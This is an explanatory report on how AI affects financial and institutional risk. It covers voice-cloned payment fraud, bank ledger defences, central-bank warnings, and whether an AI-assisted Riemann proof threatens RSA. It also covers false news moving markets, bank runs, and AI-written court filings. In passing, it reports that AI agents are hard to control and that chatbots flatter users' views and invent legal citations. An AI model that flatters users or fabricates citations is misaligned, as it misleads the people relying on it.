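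Neither total separates fraud that used AI from fraud that did not. The FBI's figures for business email compromise, in which criminals use false messages to divert companies' payments, give some indirect evidence. Reported US losses to this fraud stayed between $2.7 billion and $3 billion a year from 2022 to 2024, although voice cloning became cheap and easy in that period. Reported losses to all internet crime reached $16.6 billion in 2024. The steady losses to business email compromise count against a sudden surge in false payment orders during those years, but the figures do not cover the better tools that came later.

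Another weakness of direct counts of AI fraud is that they depend on what victims noticed. Someone who followed instructions from a fake voice rarely knows whether it came from software or a human mimic, and can't tell from a well-written email whether a person or AI wrote it.

### How banks protect a ledger from intruders

An intruder who gets into a bank's systems may copy records or change them. Changing them puts in doubt who owns what, while copying them can seriously harm customers but does not affect what anyone owns.

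Banks protect their ledgers against alteration in several overlapping ways. One is to keep separate backups, from which they can restore the ledger as it stood before someone tampered with it. This works only if they notice the tampering in time, because later backups will contain the false entries too.

Reconciliation, the regular comparison of records that should agree, helps banks notice false entries. Suppose an intruder adds €10 million to his own balance. The bank now owes its customers €10 million more, but no incoming payment explains the increase, and neither the central bank nor any other bank has a matching entry. To hide the change, he would have to alter records that other institutions hold on their own systems.

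A digital signature protects individual messages. The sender's software uses a secret key to compute a code from the exact text of an order, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone changes the amount or the account number, the check fails. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key approved the order, but not whether a fraudster deceived her.

Because balances are hard to falsify without being noticed, a thief may prefer to send payment orders in someone else's name. In 2016, intruders used the computers of Bangladesh's central bank to order the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay out nearly $1 billion. The New York bank paid $101 million before it stopped. Its ledger worked as designed, and reconciling accounts could reveal the fraud only after the money had gone.

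Recent AI-assisted attacks in the news have involved stolen data. Forbes Italia describes a hacker who used AI agents against up to 100 organizations in September 2026 and stole the details of hundreds of thousands of credit cards in five days, for about $8,000 in total. The low cost is worrying because attacks that once needed a skilled team may become possible for one person. The article also reports that criminals took over an official email account at Italy's interior ministry and sent the financial company Revolut a fake request from investigators. Revolut handed over files on about 700 customers, though nobody had broken into its systems.

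### The warnings from central banks

On 28 August 2026 Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. According to the Greek site Infocom, he called the effect of the most advanced AI models on cyber risk the most immediate AI concern for financial stability. He argued that these models could change the speed, scale and cost of attacks, and that a failure at one technology supplier could hit many banks at once. He asked firms to prepare for severe disruption at several institutions at the same time.

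The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says that more capable AI agents and freely downloadable models are making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to stability. It adds that recent incidents show how hard agents are to control, alone or in groups. Central Banking's *AI may be going too far, too fast* (2026) reports that Cornelia Holthausen of the European Central Bank warned a week earlier of several risks to stability from rapid technological advances.

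Britain had more than 200 nationally significant cyber incidents in 2025, up from 89 in 2024, according to a government count cited by Liz Oakes, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. The count covers the whole economy, not just finance, and does not show whether AI caused the increase.

AI also helps defenders, who can use it to find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers find them. In July the Bank of England said it was unclear which side would gain more, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). It expected firms to need more frequent software updates, which can also cause disruption. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, with no attacker involved.

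British authorities had already told firms in May to repair weaknesses faster, oversee their suppliers and adopt automated defences, according to the summary in RegAlert's *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* (2026). All these warnings are judgements about what could happen, and supervisors have good reason to issue them before a disaster happens.

### Could AI mathematics break encryption?

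Digital signatures and secure bank connections rely on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. If AI becomes much better at mathematics than people, it might find a way to do so.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its language model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main mathematical library, certified the proof as correct the next day. In a statement reproduced in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), they said two tools had confirmed that the code proves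 the right theorem, and several independent programs had checked the argument.

Alpöge also claims a proof of a broader version, the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which the certificate does not mention. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that by early December the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize, and no human yet fully understood the proof. It also calls the hypothesis important to cryptography, which could lead readers to assume that a proof must endanger encryption.

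RSA, a widely used method for encryption and digital signatures, relies on two secret prime numbers whose product is public. If the primes are 61 and 53, the product is 3,233, and anyone can find the primes by trial and error. If the primes have 300 digits each, a computer can still multiply them almost instantly, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a practical time.

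The Riemann hypothesis concerns how many primes there are. A standard formula estimates about 37.6 billion below one trillion, and Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) notes that this is wrong by only 38,262. In 1976 the mathematician Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, the error for any number x from 2,657 upwards is always smaller than

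√x × ln x ÷ (8π)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For one trillion, the limit is about 1.1 million. The proof turns this limit into a guarantee, even for numbers far too large for anyone to check by counting.

An attacker needs the two particular primes that a bank multiplied together to make its RSA key. There are about 10^305 primes of the size that RSA commonly uses, and a more reliable count of them does not reveal which two the bank chose.

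An attacker also did not need to wait for a proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out that some results in computing already assumed the generalized Riemann hypothesis. If a fast factoring method depended on that assumption, a criminal could have run it and checked whether the two factors multiplied to give the original number.

A more serious version of the worry is that AI could find a fast way to factor large numbers and so break RSA. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. People trust RSA largely because skilled researchers have looked for a fast method for decades and published none. That is less reassuring if AI can find ideas they missed. A successful attack would let criminals forge signatures as well as read secrets, and it could affect many institutions at once because they use the same few methods. But the Riemann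 proof is only evidence that AI can solve hard problems, and some problems may have no fast solution.

Quantum computers pose a better-understood threat, because mathematicians have known since 1994 how a sufficiently powerful one could factor large numbers. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, report that the Bank's immediate priority in this area is an orderly move to methods that resist quantum computers. Under current guidance, banks should move high-priority systems by the end of 2031 and the rest by the end of 2035. The move would also protect them if AI discovered a way to factor large numbers. The new methods rely on other problems that nobody has proved to be hard, so banks also need to be able to change methods quickly.

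### Call-backs, delays and second approvals

No advance in encryption would have stopped the Arup or Fideuram transfers. Intesa Sanpaolo's advice to corporate clients, *Cybersecurity and Digital Fraud* (2026), describes people as the primary target of increasingly sophisticated fraud. It was published in July, after the Fideuram fraud but before the public knew of it.

The simplest defence is a call-back, in which the employee ends the conversation and rings the supposed sender on a number the company already has on file. Even a perfect imitation of the voice is then not enough, because the fraudster would also have to control that phone line. At Fideuram, the confirming call came in from outside, so the fraudsters chose who was speaking.

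The employee also has to call the right person. Fideuram's finance department received a genuine instruction from the bank's chairman, who would have confirmed it. Only a call to Intesa's chief executive, the supposed source of the request, would have exposed the fraud. Staff may hesitate to question someone that senior, so the rule has to apply to everyone, including the chairman.

Two-person approval works only if the second person checks independently. If each approver spots 80 per cent of false orders, 4 per cent get past two independent checks, but 20 per cent get through when the second approver simply trusts the first. The same problem could arise if AI agents start making payments, because a second agent checking the first may miss the same false orders if both are built on the same model. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that human supervision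 of every action by an AI agent was unlikely to be realistic, according to Cyprus Mail.

Delaying a payment gives people time to have doubts while the money is still in the account. Fideuram noticed the irregularities quickly, so a one-day hold on large transfers to new foreign accounts might have saved most of the €95 million. Such a hold would also delay honest customers' urgent payments. As a compromise, British law has since October 2024 allowed banks to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

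### Costly or systemic

So far, false payment orders seem to have cost their victims money without threatening the financial system. Other banks could still rely on their records and continue to pay one another. The €36 million Fideuram is still missing came from its own treasury, and it manages about €450 billion for its clients. Arup said the fraud had not affected its financial stability. Interpol's estimate for all online fraud is about a third of 1 per cent of world output.

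A systemic failure would have to spread to institutions that had not been defrauded. The most likely route is a shared supplier, which is why Bailey asked for plans that cover several firms at once. Milliken and Seers report that the Bank of England cited recent cloud outages at Microsoft and Google as a reason not to depend on one provider of critical software. An outage of a few hours mainly delays payments. But if banks could not agree for several days on who owned what, businesses could fail to pay wages and suppliers, and customers would have reason to withdraw whatever they could, even if every backup was intact.

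## False news, market prices and bank runs

A false news report reaches thousands of strangers at once, and some of them will sell shares or withdraw deposits because of it, whereas a fraudulent payment order has to deceive one particular clerk. Share prices usually recover within minutes of a denial, but a bank may not recover if it has sold assets at a loss to repay frightened customers.

### How a false report moves a price

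Suppose an investor owns a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. The fund trades at $100 when she reads that a bomb has gone off in Washington. If the report is true, she expects the price to fall to $95, since the index lost about 5 per cent on the day trading resumed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. She thinks the report has a one in ten chance of being true. The fund is then worth $99.50 to her (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 95), and she should sell at any higher price. Checking the report takes minutes, and if it is true, other people will have sold by then, so she sells before checking.

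If other traders reason the same way, the price drops to about $99.50 within seconds, even though they all think the report is probably false. The price recovers when someone credible denies the report.

Computers make the drop in prices faster and sometimes deeper. Fortune (2013) described services that tag the words in a news story, score each word as good or bad for prices and add up the scores. A trading program can act on the total before anyone has judged whether the story is plausible. Other programs don't use the news and sell because the price is falling. If the firms that normally stand ready to buy also withdraw their offers, each further sale pushes the price down more.

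### The hacked AP account and the fake Pentagon picture

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) and falsely posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 fell 0.93 per cent, a paper loss that Reuters estimated at $136.5 billion (cited in International Business Times). Oil prices and US government bond yields also fell (Associated Press, 2013). The AP disowned the message about four minutes after it appeared, and share prices recovered within about five more minutes.

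It is unclear whether people or programs sold first. Gambini (2015), in *With One False Tweet, Computer-Based Hack Crash Led to Real Panic*, reports that the speed of the fall led people to blame algorithms. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, told *Fortune* that the first high-speed trading firms reacted 15 seconds after the tweet, which is very slow for programs built to respond in milliseconds. He thought people made the first trades and programs then joined the selling. A fifth of the market's trading volume disappeared in 20 seconds.

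On 22 May 2023 a picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, spread on the same network. It may have been the first AI-generated image to move the market, according to The Standard's *Bogus photo of explosion at Pentagon jolts stocks*. Estimates of the fall in the S&P 500 range from 0.26 to about 0.3 per cent. TRT World's *How fake image of Pentagon explosion sparked panic and a market meltdown* says the disturbance lasted at least ten minutes, while Snopes says only that the picture may have caused it. Local authorities debunked the report within 20 minutes, according to Kertscher of the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

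The AI-made picture caused a fall of 0.29 per cent, about a third of the 0.93 per cent fall in 2013, when hackers posted a single sentence of text from an account that traders had good reason to trust. The picture came from accounts with little standing, including one that imitated Bloomberg News. It showed a building that did not look like the Pentagon, and no witness posted a second view. If a real attack would have lowered prices by 5 per cent, the falls suggest that traders saw about a 19 per cent chance that the 2013 news was true and about a 6 per cent chance that the later news was. The comparison is rough, because the two supposed attacks differed and automatic selling can exaggerate a fall, but it fits market analyst Pat O'Hare's remark in TRT World that the decline after the picture was small for such bad news.

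The length of the disturbance depends on how long it takes to check the facts. John Scott-Railton, a disinformation researcher at the University of Toronto, pointed out that too many people could look out of a window and see that the Pentagon was not on fire, but he worried about a fake set somewhere more remote. In *When fake news meets oil markets*, Hilotin similarly worries that false reports about pipelines and tankers can move the price of oil before the authorities confirm anything. The article features a company that sells verification software, and the past hoaxes it describes, such as the AP hack, did not need AI.

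### Cases from 2025 and 2026

The largest recent market swing caused by false news began with an ordinary error. On the morning of 7 April 2025, a false headline appeared on X (formerly Twitter) that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in his new tariffs. The S&P 500 gained $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, then lost $2.5 trillion by 10:41 after the White House denied the story, according to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*.

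Traders who looked for confirmation seemed to find it, because several outlets were repeating the same unconfirmed claim. According to PolitiFact, the television channel CNBC showed the claim from X in an on-screen graphic, and Reuters then ran a story crediting CNBC. An anonymous X account with nearly a million followers had also posted the headline, and when someone asked its owner for his source, he answered "Reuters". The Arup video call was misleading in a similar way, because the same fraudsters had faked all the colleagues on it. The claim was also believable, and Trump did announce a 90-day pause two days later. The index rose 9.5 per cent that day.

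A forged letter that circulated on X on 22 July 2025 had less effect. In it, Jerome Powell, then chair of the US central bank, seemed to resign. The seal contained nonsensical characters, and Lead Stories' *Jerome Powell Did NOT Write a July 22 Federal Reserve Resignation Letter* (2025) concluded that the letter was most likely made with AI. According to Banking Dive, Senator Mike Lee shared it, then deleted it and told reporters he had noticed within seconds that nobody else had the news. The letter apparently did not move the market. Six days earlier, press reports that Trump might fire Powell had cut the S&P 500 by 0.6 per cent for about an hour, according to Fortune (2025). Bond and currency traders may also be growing numb to dubious headlines, a possibility raised in *Risk.net*'s *Taco trades and fake news fatigue*.

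The clearest case of AI forgery aimed at a share price comes from Britain, where an investor built up a stake in the oil and gas company Touchstone Exploration and then invented a £154 million takeover bid, hoping to sell when the share price rose. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Man sentenced over £154m fake takeover bid targeting UK-listed company* (2026), he forged the documents with ChatGPT, made up several identities and met the chief executive in a London hotel under a false name. He stood to gain up to £70,000. In November 2026 a judge gave him a suspended prison sentence.

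Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Market Abuse* (2026) explains that Touchstone noticed errors in the papers and could find no trace of the lawyers supposedly working on the bid. The law firm's *Suspect Takeover Bids* (2026) likens the affair to a 2012 case in which the Australian department store chain David Jones received a dubious offer and felt obliged to announce it. Its shares rose about 15 per cent, then fell 10 per cent when the supposed bidder withdrew. ChatGPT saved the Touchstone forger some work, but he still had to deceive a company that made its own inquiries.

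People who sold as prices fell in 2013 lost money to those who bought from them. Hunsader compared such episodes to "a lot of paper cuts". The companies had the same factories, customers and debts after the scare as before it, so buyers had a reason to return. A bank lacks that protection because its ability to pay depends partly on what its customers believe.

### How a rumour can break a sound bank

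Banks accept deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lend most of the money for years. In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed that this arrangement can cause a run even at a bank with good loans.

Imagine a bank with 100 customers who have deposited £1 each. It holds £20 in cash and has lent out £80. The borrowers will repay in full, with interest, if the bank waits. If it needs the money today, it has to sell the loans to a buyer who can demand a discount, and it gets only £56. The bank can pay everyone in the long run but can raise only £76 at short notice.

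The bank pays customers in the order they arrive. The first 20 withdrawals come out of cash and cause no losses. After that, the bank has to sell £1 of loans for every 70p it pays out, and the customers still waiting bear the loss.

| Customers who withdraw today | Loans left | Deposits left | Left for each £1 of remaining deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | £80.00 | £80 | £1.00 |
| 40 | £51.43 | £60 | 86p |
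| 60 | £22.86 | £40 | 57p |
| 76 | £0 | £24 | nothing |

If a customer expects the others to keep their money in the bank, she should keep hers there too and collect interest. If she expects them all to withdraw, she should hurry to do the same, because the last 24 people in the queue get nothing. Either expectation comes true if all the customers share it. Economists call each outcome an equilibrium because nobody can do better by acting differently alone.

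A depositor can be better off withdrawing her money even when a run is unlikely. Suppose she has £1 in the bank and earns 2p in interest if she stays and there is no run. In a full run, she loses the whole pound if she stays and has a 76 per cent chance of getting it back if she joins the queue. If p is the probability of a run, the expected value in pounds is 1.02 × (1 − p) for staying and (1 − p) + 0.76p for withdrawing. Withdrawing becomes the better choice once p exceeds 0.02 ÷ 0.78, or about 2.6 per cent.

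This is why a false rumour can make a bank fail. Suppose someone posts that the bank has made bad loans. A customer who has checked the accounts and knows the post is false should still withdraw her money if she thinks there is a 3 per cent chance that the others will panic. If they do, the bank sells its loans at a loss of £24 and fails. The bank would need to convince each customer that the others are calm, which is a problem of common knowledge.

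### What deposit insurance changes

If the government promises to repay every deposit, the customer in the example gets her money whether or not the others leave. Neither she nor anyone else has a reason to run, so a credible promise may cost the government nothing when the bank is sound. A central bank can do something similar by lending the bank cash against its loans, so that the bank doesn't have to sell them quickly.

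Deposit insurance usually has a limit, which in the United States is $250,000 per depositor at each bank. Households rarely have more than that in an account, but a company may keep several months of wages there. The customers with a rational reason to run are therefore mostly firms and wealthy people, who can withdraw large sums with a few transfers. Insured customers may still leave if they do not know about the guarantee, do not trust it, or fear a delay before they can pay their bills.

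### Can £10 of advertising move £1 million?

In February 2025 the British research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper published the best-known estimate of how much AI could add to this danger. They used generative AI to produce headlines, websites and social media posts suggesting that customers' money was unsafe, and showed samples to 500 people in the UK. According to Tech Monitor, 33.6 per cent said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2 per cent said they were somewhat likely to. *Study suggests AI-generated ‘fake news’ could harm banks* (ABA Banking Journal, 2025) reports that about 80 per cent were likely to share the material.

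The study projected from these answers that 1,000 advertisements would lead at least 405 people to move their money. At an average balance of £8,267, they would move about £3.3 million, or £10.7 million if viewers also shared the content. The headline estimate was that £10 of advertising could move up to £1 million. Reuters says the study calculated this from average deposits, the price of advertisements and estimates of how many people would see them.

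The estimate depends on the projection that, of 1,000 people who answered like the sample, 405 would act. Of those 1,000, 608 would say they were likely to. The projection matches the assumption that 80 per cent of the first group and half of the second would act (269 + 136 = 405), or two-thirds of all those who expressed an intention. That share is very high, because ticking a box in a survey takes much less effort than moving a main bank account. Survey participants have also been asked to look at the material, while most people scroll past an advertisement. The table changes only the share who act.

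| Share of the 608 who act | People per 1,000 | Deposits moved, before sharing | Moved per £10, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| About two-thirds (the study) | 405 | £3.3 million | £1 million |
| 10% | 61 | £503,000 | £150,000 |
| 1% | 6 | £50,000 | £15,000 |
| 0.1% | Fewer than 1 | £5,000 | £1,500 |

Even at £15,000 for £10, an advertiser can reach no more customers than the bank has, and a bank fails when it loses a large share of its deposits. If every customer of the example bank saw the fakes and 1 per cent of those who said they would move their money did so, the bank would lose 0.6 per cent of its deposits. It holds 20 per cent of deposits in cash, so about a third of those people would have to follow through to use it up. Their average balance of £8,267 was also far below the £85,000 that the British scheme guaranteed at the time, so most of them had little to gain by leaving.

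A simple recalculation can also underestimate withdrawals, because it ignores people who withdraw their money when they see others doing so. A few large companies could also withdraw as much as thousands of households. The study identifies a cheap method of attack but doesn't show that it works. The OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025) lists it as a hazard because no run had occurred.

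### Simulated depositors and messages from the bank

Researchers cannot ethically start a rumour about a real bank to see who withdraws, so Kazinnik (2024), in *Bank Run, Interrupted*, used a language model to simulate depositors. She gave each simulated person an age, gender, income, level of education and some uninsured deposits. She then asked whether that person would withdraw after reading a viral post about a run on another local bank, which urged readers to get their money out first thing on Monday.

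She then varied what the depositors learned next. Some heard that a friend had already withdrawn money. Others received a formal email from the bank, a short text from their contact there, or a headline in which the president or the chair of the Federal Reserve called the banks sound. One group saw a Reserve Bank post about the devastation caused by bank runs in the 1930s. For comparison, one group saw a headline about mild November weather and another saw nothing more.

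To check the model, Kazinnik put the same questions to 1,200 Americans in March 2025. The online appendix to *Bank Run, Interrupted* compares their explanations with those of the simulated depositors, and the two are often similar. One person reasoned that a true emergency "would be headline news", and a simulated depositor preferred verified statements to rumours. But with about 150 people for each message, a difference between two messages of less than around 11 percentage points could plausibly be due to chance. A quarter of the simulated depositors had not completed high school, compared with 12 per cent of Americans and 1 per cent of the human respondents, so the survey provides little evidence about that group.

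Kazinnik used the human answers to correct the model's and fed the results into a simulated network of 600 depositors, each linked to about eight others. In each round, depositors became more inclined to leave as more of their neighbours left. Because the human answers helped set up this simulation, they are not an independent test of how the run spreads.

In the version published in *Management Science*, she concludes that direct, personal messages from the bank substantially reduce customers' intention to withdraw, provided the messages offer strong reassurance and state explicitly that the bank will survive. This is useful to a sound bank facing a false rumour, but a failing bank or a fraudster posing as a bank can send the same message. On 9 March 2023, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank asked clients to stay calm, but they withdrew $42 billion that day.

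### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise new capital. More than 90 per cent of its deposits were above the insurance limit, and many belonged to technology start-ups that shared the same investors. PYMNTS's *The Next Bank Run May Start With an AI Hack* attributes the bank's collapse to interest-rate risk and pressure on its cash, not to AI or fraud. The bad news that customers shared on Twitter to warn each other was largely true.

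Credit Suisse was also in real trouble. It had lost more than 7 billion Swiss francs in 2022 after years of scandals, and customers were already leaving. Beall, Blask and Reynolds (2026) note in *Narrative Integrity Risk* that negative posts preceded its first run. A main shareholder really had refused to provide more capital, and they note that posts about the refusal went viral during the second run.

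Beall and colleagues cite these cases as confirmation from the Financial Stability Board that social media manipulation influenced depositors, but the findings they describe are weaker. The Board's October 2024 analysis found that share prices fell more sharply at banks that people had discussed heavily before a run. Discussion by worried customers is not manipulation, and people naturally talk more about banks that are in trouble.

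However, weak balance sheets do not fully explain bank runs. Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024), in *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, used payment data to identify 22 US banks that suffered runs in March 2023, only two of which failed. Large depositors drove the withdrawals, and many banks with similarly weak balance sheets had no run. This fits the Diamond-Dybvig logic, in which weakness makes a run possible and depositors' expectations determine whether it happens. Ruano and Rajan (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, treat Twitter as a catalyst for the run on Silicon Valley Bank but caution that nobody has shown that communication alone can cause a run.

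The rumours about Metro Bank in 2019 came closer to a test of what false news can do to a bank. They too drew on a real problem, since the bank had admitted a serious accounting error a few months earlier, but the bank stayed open.

The speed of withdrawals could still decide whether a weak bank survives. In 2008 customers of Washington Mutual, a failing US bank, withdrew $16.7 billion in ten days. Silicon Valley Bank lost two and a half times as much in one day and expected to lose a further $100 billion the next. It tried to borrow from the Federal Reserve but could not transfer enough collateral in time. Phone banking and a tightly connected group of customers explain part of that speed, and social media probably explains some of the rest. AI-written rumours and AI agents that move deposits on their own could make runs even faster.

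## Cheap writing and institutions that relied on its cost

AI can leave an institution with more writing than it can handle, even when nobody is being deceived. In February 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received five times its usual number of stories, apparently because people had started writing them with AI. The editors could not keep up and temporarily stopped taking submissions. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) uses the episode to introduce a study of American federal courts, which cannot stop taking new cases in the same way.

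Writing used to take effort, which helped readers. They received fewer letters, because most people with a half-formed complaint never wrote it out, and they could infer something about the sender from the effort a letter took. A chatbot can write a letter in seconds, so readers get more letters and learn less from each one.

### When effort carries information

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an act can reveal a quality that nobody can see directly. The act has to cost more for people who lack the quality, which makes it a costly signal. It separates able applicants from less able ones if

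cost to an able applicant < gain from sending the signal < cost to a less able applicant

Suppose a tailored job application raises a programmer's expected earnings by $10. A programmer who understands the job can write one in ten minutes, and she values that time at $5. A weaker programmer would need an hour to work out what the employer wants, and he values that time at $30. She writes a tailored application and he sends a standard one, so the employer can tell them apart. If a chatbot can write a tailored application for either of them for 10 cents, they both send one, and the employer can no longer tell them apart by whether the application is tailored.

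Effort can also show how much somebody cares. Two residents may value an evening equally, but only the one who cares strongly about a new road will give it up to write to the council. Once writing a letter takes almost no effort, the resident who barely cares will send one too.

### Job applications on Freelancer.com

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers advertise small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on whether the applicant had read the advertisement and understood the task. The website's records also showed how long most applicants took to apply after opening the advertisement.

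Before ChatGPT, freelancers took a minute and a half on average to write a proposal. Those who took longer wrote better-tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Raising a proposal's tailoring score by one standard deviation, a typical difference between proposals, improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as lowering their bid by $26, on jobs worth $30 to $250.

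In April 2023 the website introduced a tool that writes proposals with AI. These proposals scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals written before ChatGPT. The AI-written proposals that took more time scored lower. By 2024 a high score no longer predicted good work, and its value to employers had fallen to about $15. The average job attracted 63 applications after ChatGPT's release, up from 29. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers considered only 17 of them, up from 12.

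The researchers built a model of the market before ChatGPT and removed the written proposals to isolate the effect of losing the signal. In this simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often, because able freelancers tended to need higher pay and could no longer show that they were worth it. Average wages fell by 5 per cent, which offset the weaker hires and left employers about as well off as before, but freelancers were worse off.

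The simulation assumes that proposals carry no information, but employers still paid a little for good ones in 2024. In the real market, employers filled jobs and freelancers completed them at almost the same rates as before. Ratings probably did not replace the lost signal, because an applicant's visible record explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability. AI may instead have helped weaker programmers finish small jobs, which would hide some of the damage from worse hiring.

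The time that freelancers spent on an application still predicted good work after ChatGPT was released. If the website showed employers how long each applicant spent, applicants would soon learn to leave the page open while they did something else.

### Why a queue can grow suddenly

An employer can ignore most applications. A court has to deal with every case, and a government agency may have to consider every public comment. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows what happens as the number of arrivals approaches the number the institution can handle. In the simplest model, arrivals are random, each case takes a random amount of work, and one judge takes the cases in order. Then

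average time to finish a case = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

If the judge can handle 100 cases a month, the results are as follows.

| New cases a month | Spare capacity | Average time to finish a case |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.6 days |
| 90 | 10 | 3 days |
| 98 | 2 | 15 days |
| 99 | 1 | 30 days |

When new cases rise from 90 to 98 a month, an increase of 9 per cent, the average case takes five times as long. The judge can handle 100 cases a month, so the spare capacity for catching up after a busy week shrinks from ten cases a month to two. If more than 100 cases arrive each month, the backlog keeps growing. Real lawsuits take much longer than in this example because the parties need time to prepare, but the time they spend waiting for the judge can rise just as abruptly. Cases that each need more work have a similar effect, because the judge can handle fewer of them.

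### Lawsuits without lawyers

Shah and Levy studied more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts from fiscal year 2005 to 2026, excluding those brought by prisoners. For most of that period, about 11 per cent involved a party without a lawyer (a self-represented, or *pro se*, litigant). The share reached 14.5 per cent in fiscal 2024 and 16.8 per cent in fiscal 2025, which ended that September. The number of such cases rose from an average of about 23,200 a year to 41,490. Cases in which both sides had lawyers grew by only about 7 per cent.

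The number of self-represented plaintiffs roughly doubled, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. The growth was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the early work is setting out what happened, and there was very little in areas such as patents. In all but six states, there were more self-represented cases in fiscal 2025 than in any year before ChatGPT.

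Vermont had the sharpest rise, from about 45 cases a year to more than 1,100 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all the new plaintiffs were immigrants asking a judge to order the authorities to decide their overdue applications. Online guides advised them to draft the papers with AI and file in Vermont, where the court was fast. One applicant described using Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot and then paying a lawyer $150 to check the draft.

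Self-represented litigants also produced more paper once they were in court. A court's docket lists every motion, reply, order and hearing in a case. In the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases generated 158 per cent more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI, mainly because there were more cases. Entries per self-represented case rose by 38 per cent, from 16.9 to 23.3. Where both sides had lawyers, entries per case rose by 23 per cent, perhaps because lawyers use AI too.

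Thubron's *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits* retells a *New York Times* story about a Minnesota man whose case shows how the extra entries arise. His first complaint was handwritten, and a federal court dismissed it within a month because the court had no power to hear the case. Three months later, with help from ChatGPT and Claude, he filed a typed complaint and 50 further documents. Court staff had to read each document and enter it on the docket before the judge dismissed the case again.

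Despite the extra work, courts closed about the same share of self-represented cases within 180 days as they had before the pandemic. This suggests that they had some spare capacity, although judges and clerks may also have worked longer hours or spent less time on each document. Shah has warned that courts will "basically have to grind to a halt" if they cannot manage the increase, according to *MIT Expert Warns Courts "Will Basically Have to Grind to a Halt"* (Futurism), but his own data do not show this happening yet. Other kinds of cases may use up any spare capacity first. *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the federal court in Colorado expects its civil caseload to double this year, partly because of petitions from people in immigration detention.

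Shah and Levy checked for AI use directly by running 200 complaints (the documents that start a lawsuit) from each year from 2019 to 2026 through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-written text. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, 10.5 per cent of those from 2025 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026. With a sample of 200, the true figure for 2026 could plausibly be between 13 and 24 per cent. Lawyers wrote many of the sampled complaints, so the share of self-represented plaintiffs who use AI may well be higher than 18 per cent.

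### More citations and more dismissals

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found a similar rise in self-represented plaintiffs, from 11.3 per cent of cases before ChatGPT to 16.9 per cent afterwards. Both studies use the same federal database, so neither independently confirms the other. Cohen-Sasson mainly adds a comparison of complaints that look AI-written with those that do not.

The comparison uses 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs, in civil rights cases and a group of cases under other statutes. Cohen-Sasson flagged complaints with unusually even sentence lengths, a varied vocabulary and many of the words that chatbots overuse. A few complaints from before ChatGPT also fit this description, so the increase is the useful figure. Among complaints written freely rather than on a court form, the flagged share rose by 13.9 percentage points.

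The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words against 4.4 in the unflagged ones, but they did worse in court. Among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1 per cent of the flagged ones and 53.6 per cent of the others. About 48 per cent of the flagged cases ended before the defendant had answered, compared with 39 per cent of the others. Plaintiffs seldom won in either group, and the number of wins is too small for a useful comparison.

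One explanation is that a chatbot can supply citations (some of them invented) more easily than the personal facts that make a claim plausible to a judge. Easier drafting may also lead people to file weaker claims. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so a plaintiff may overrate her case. Cohen-Sasson's data cannot separate these explanations. The method may also make AI look less helpful than it is, because it is less likely to flag a careful plaintiff who rewrites the draft in her own words.

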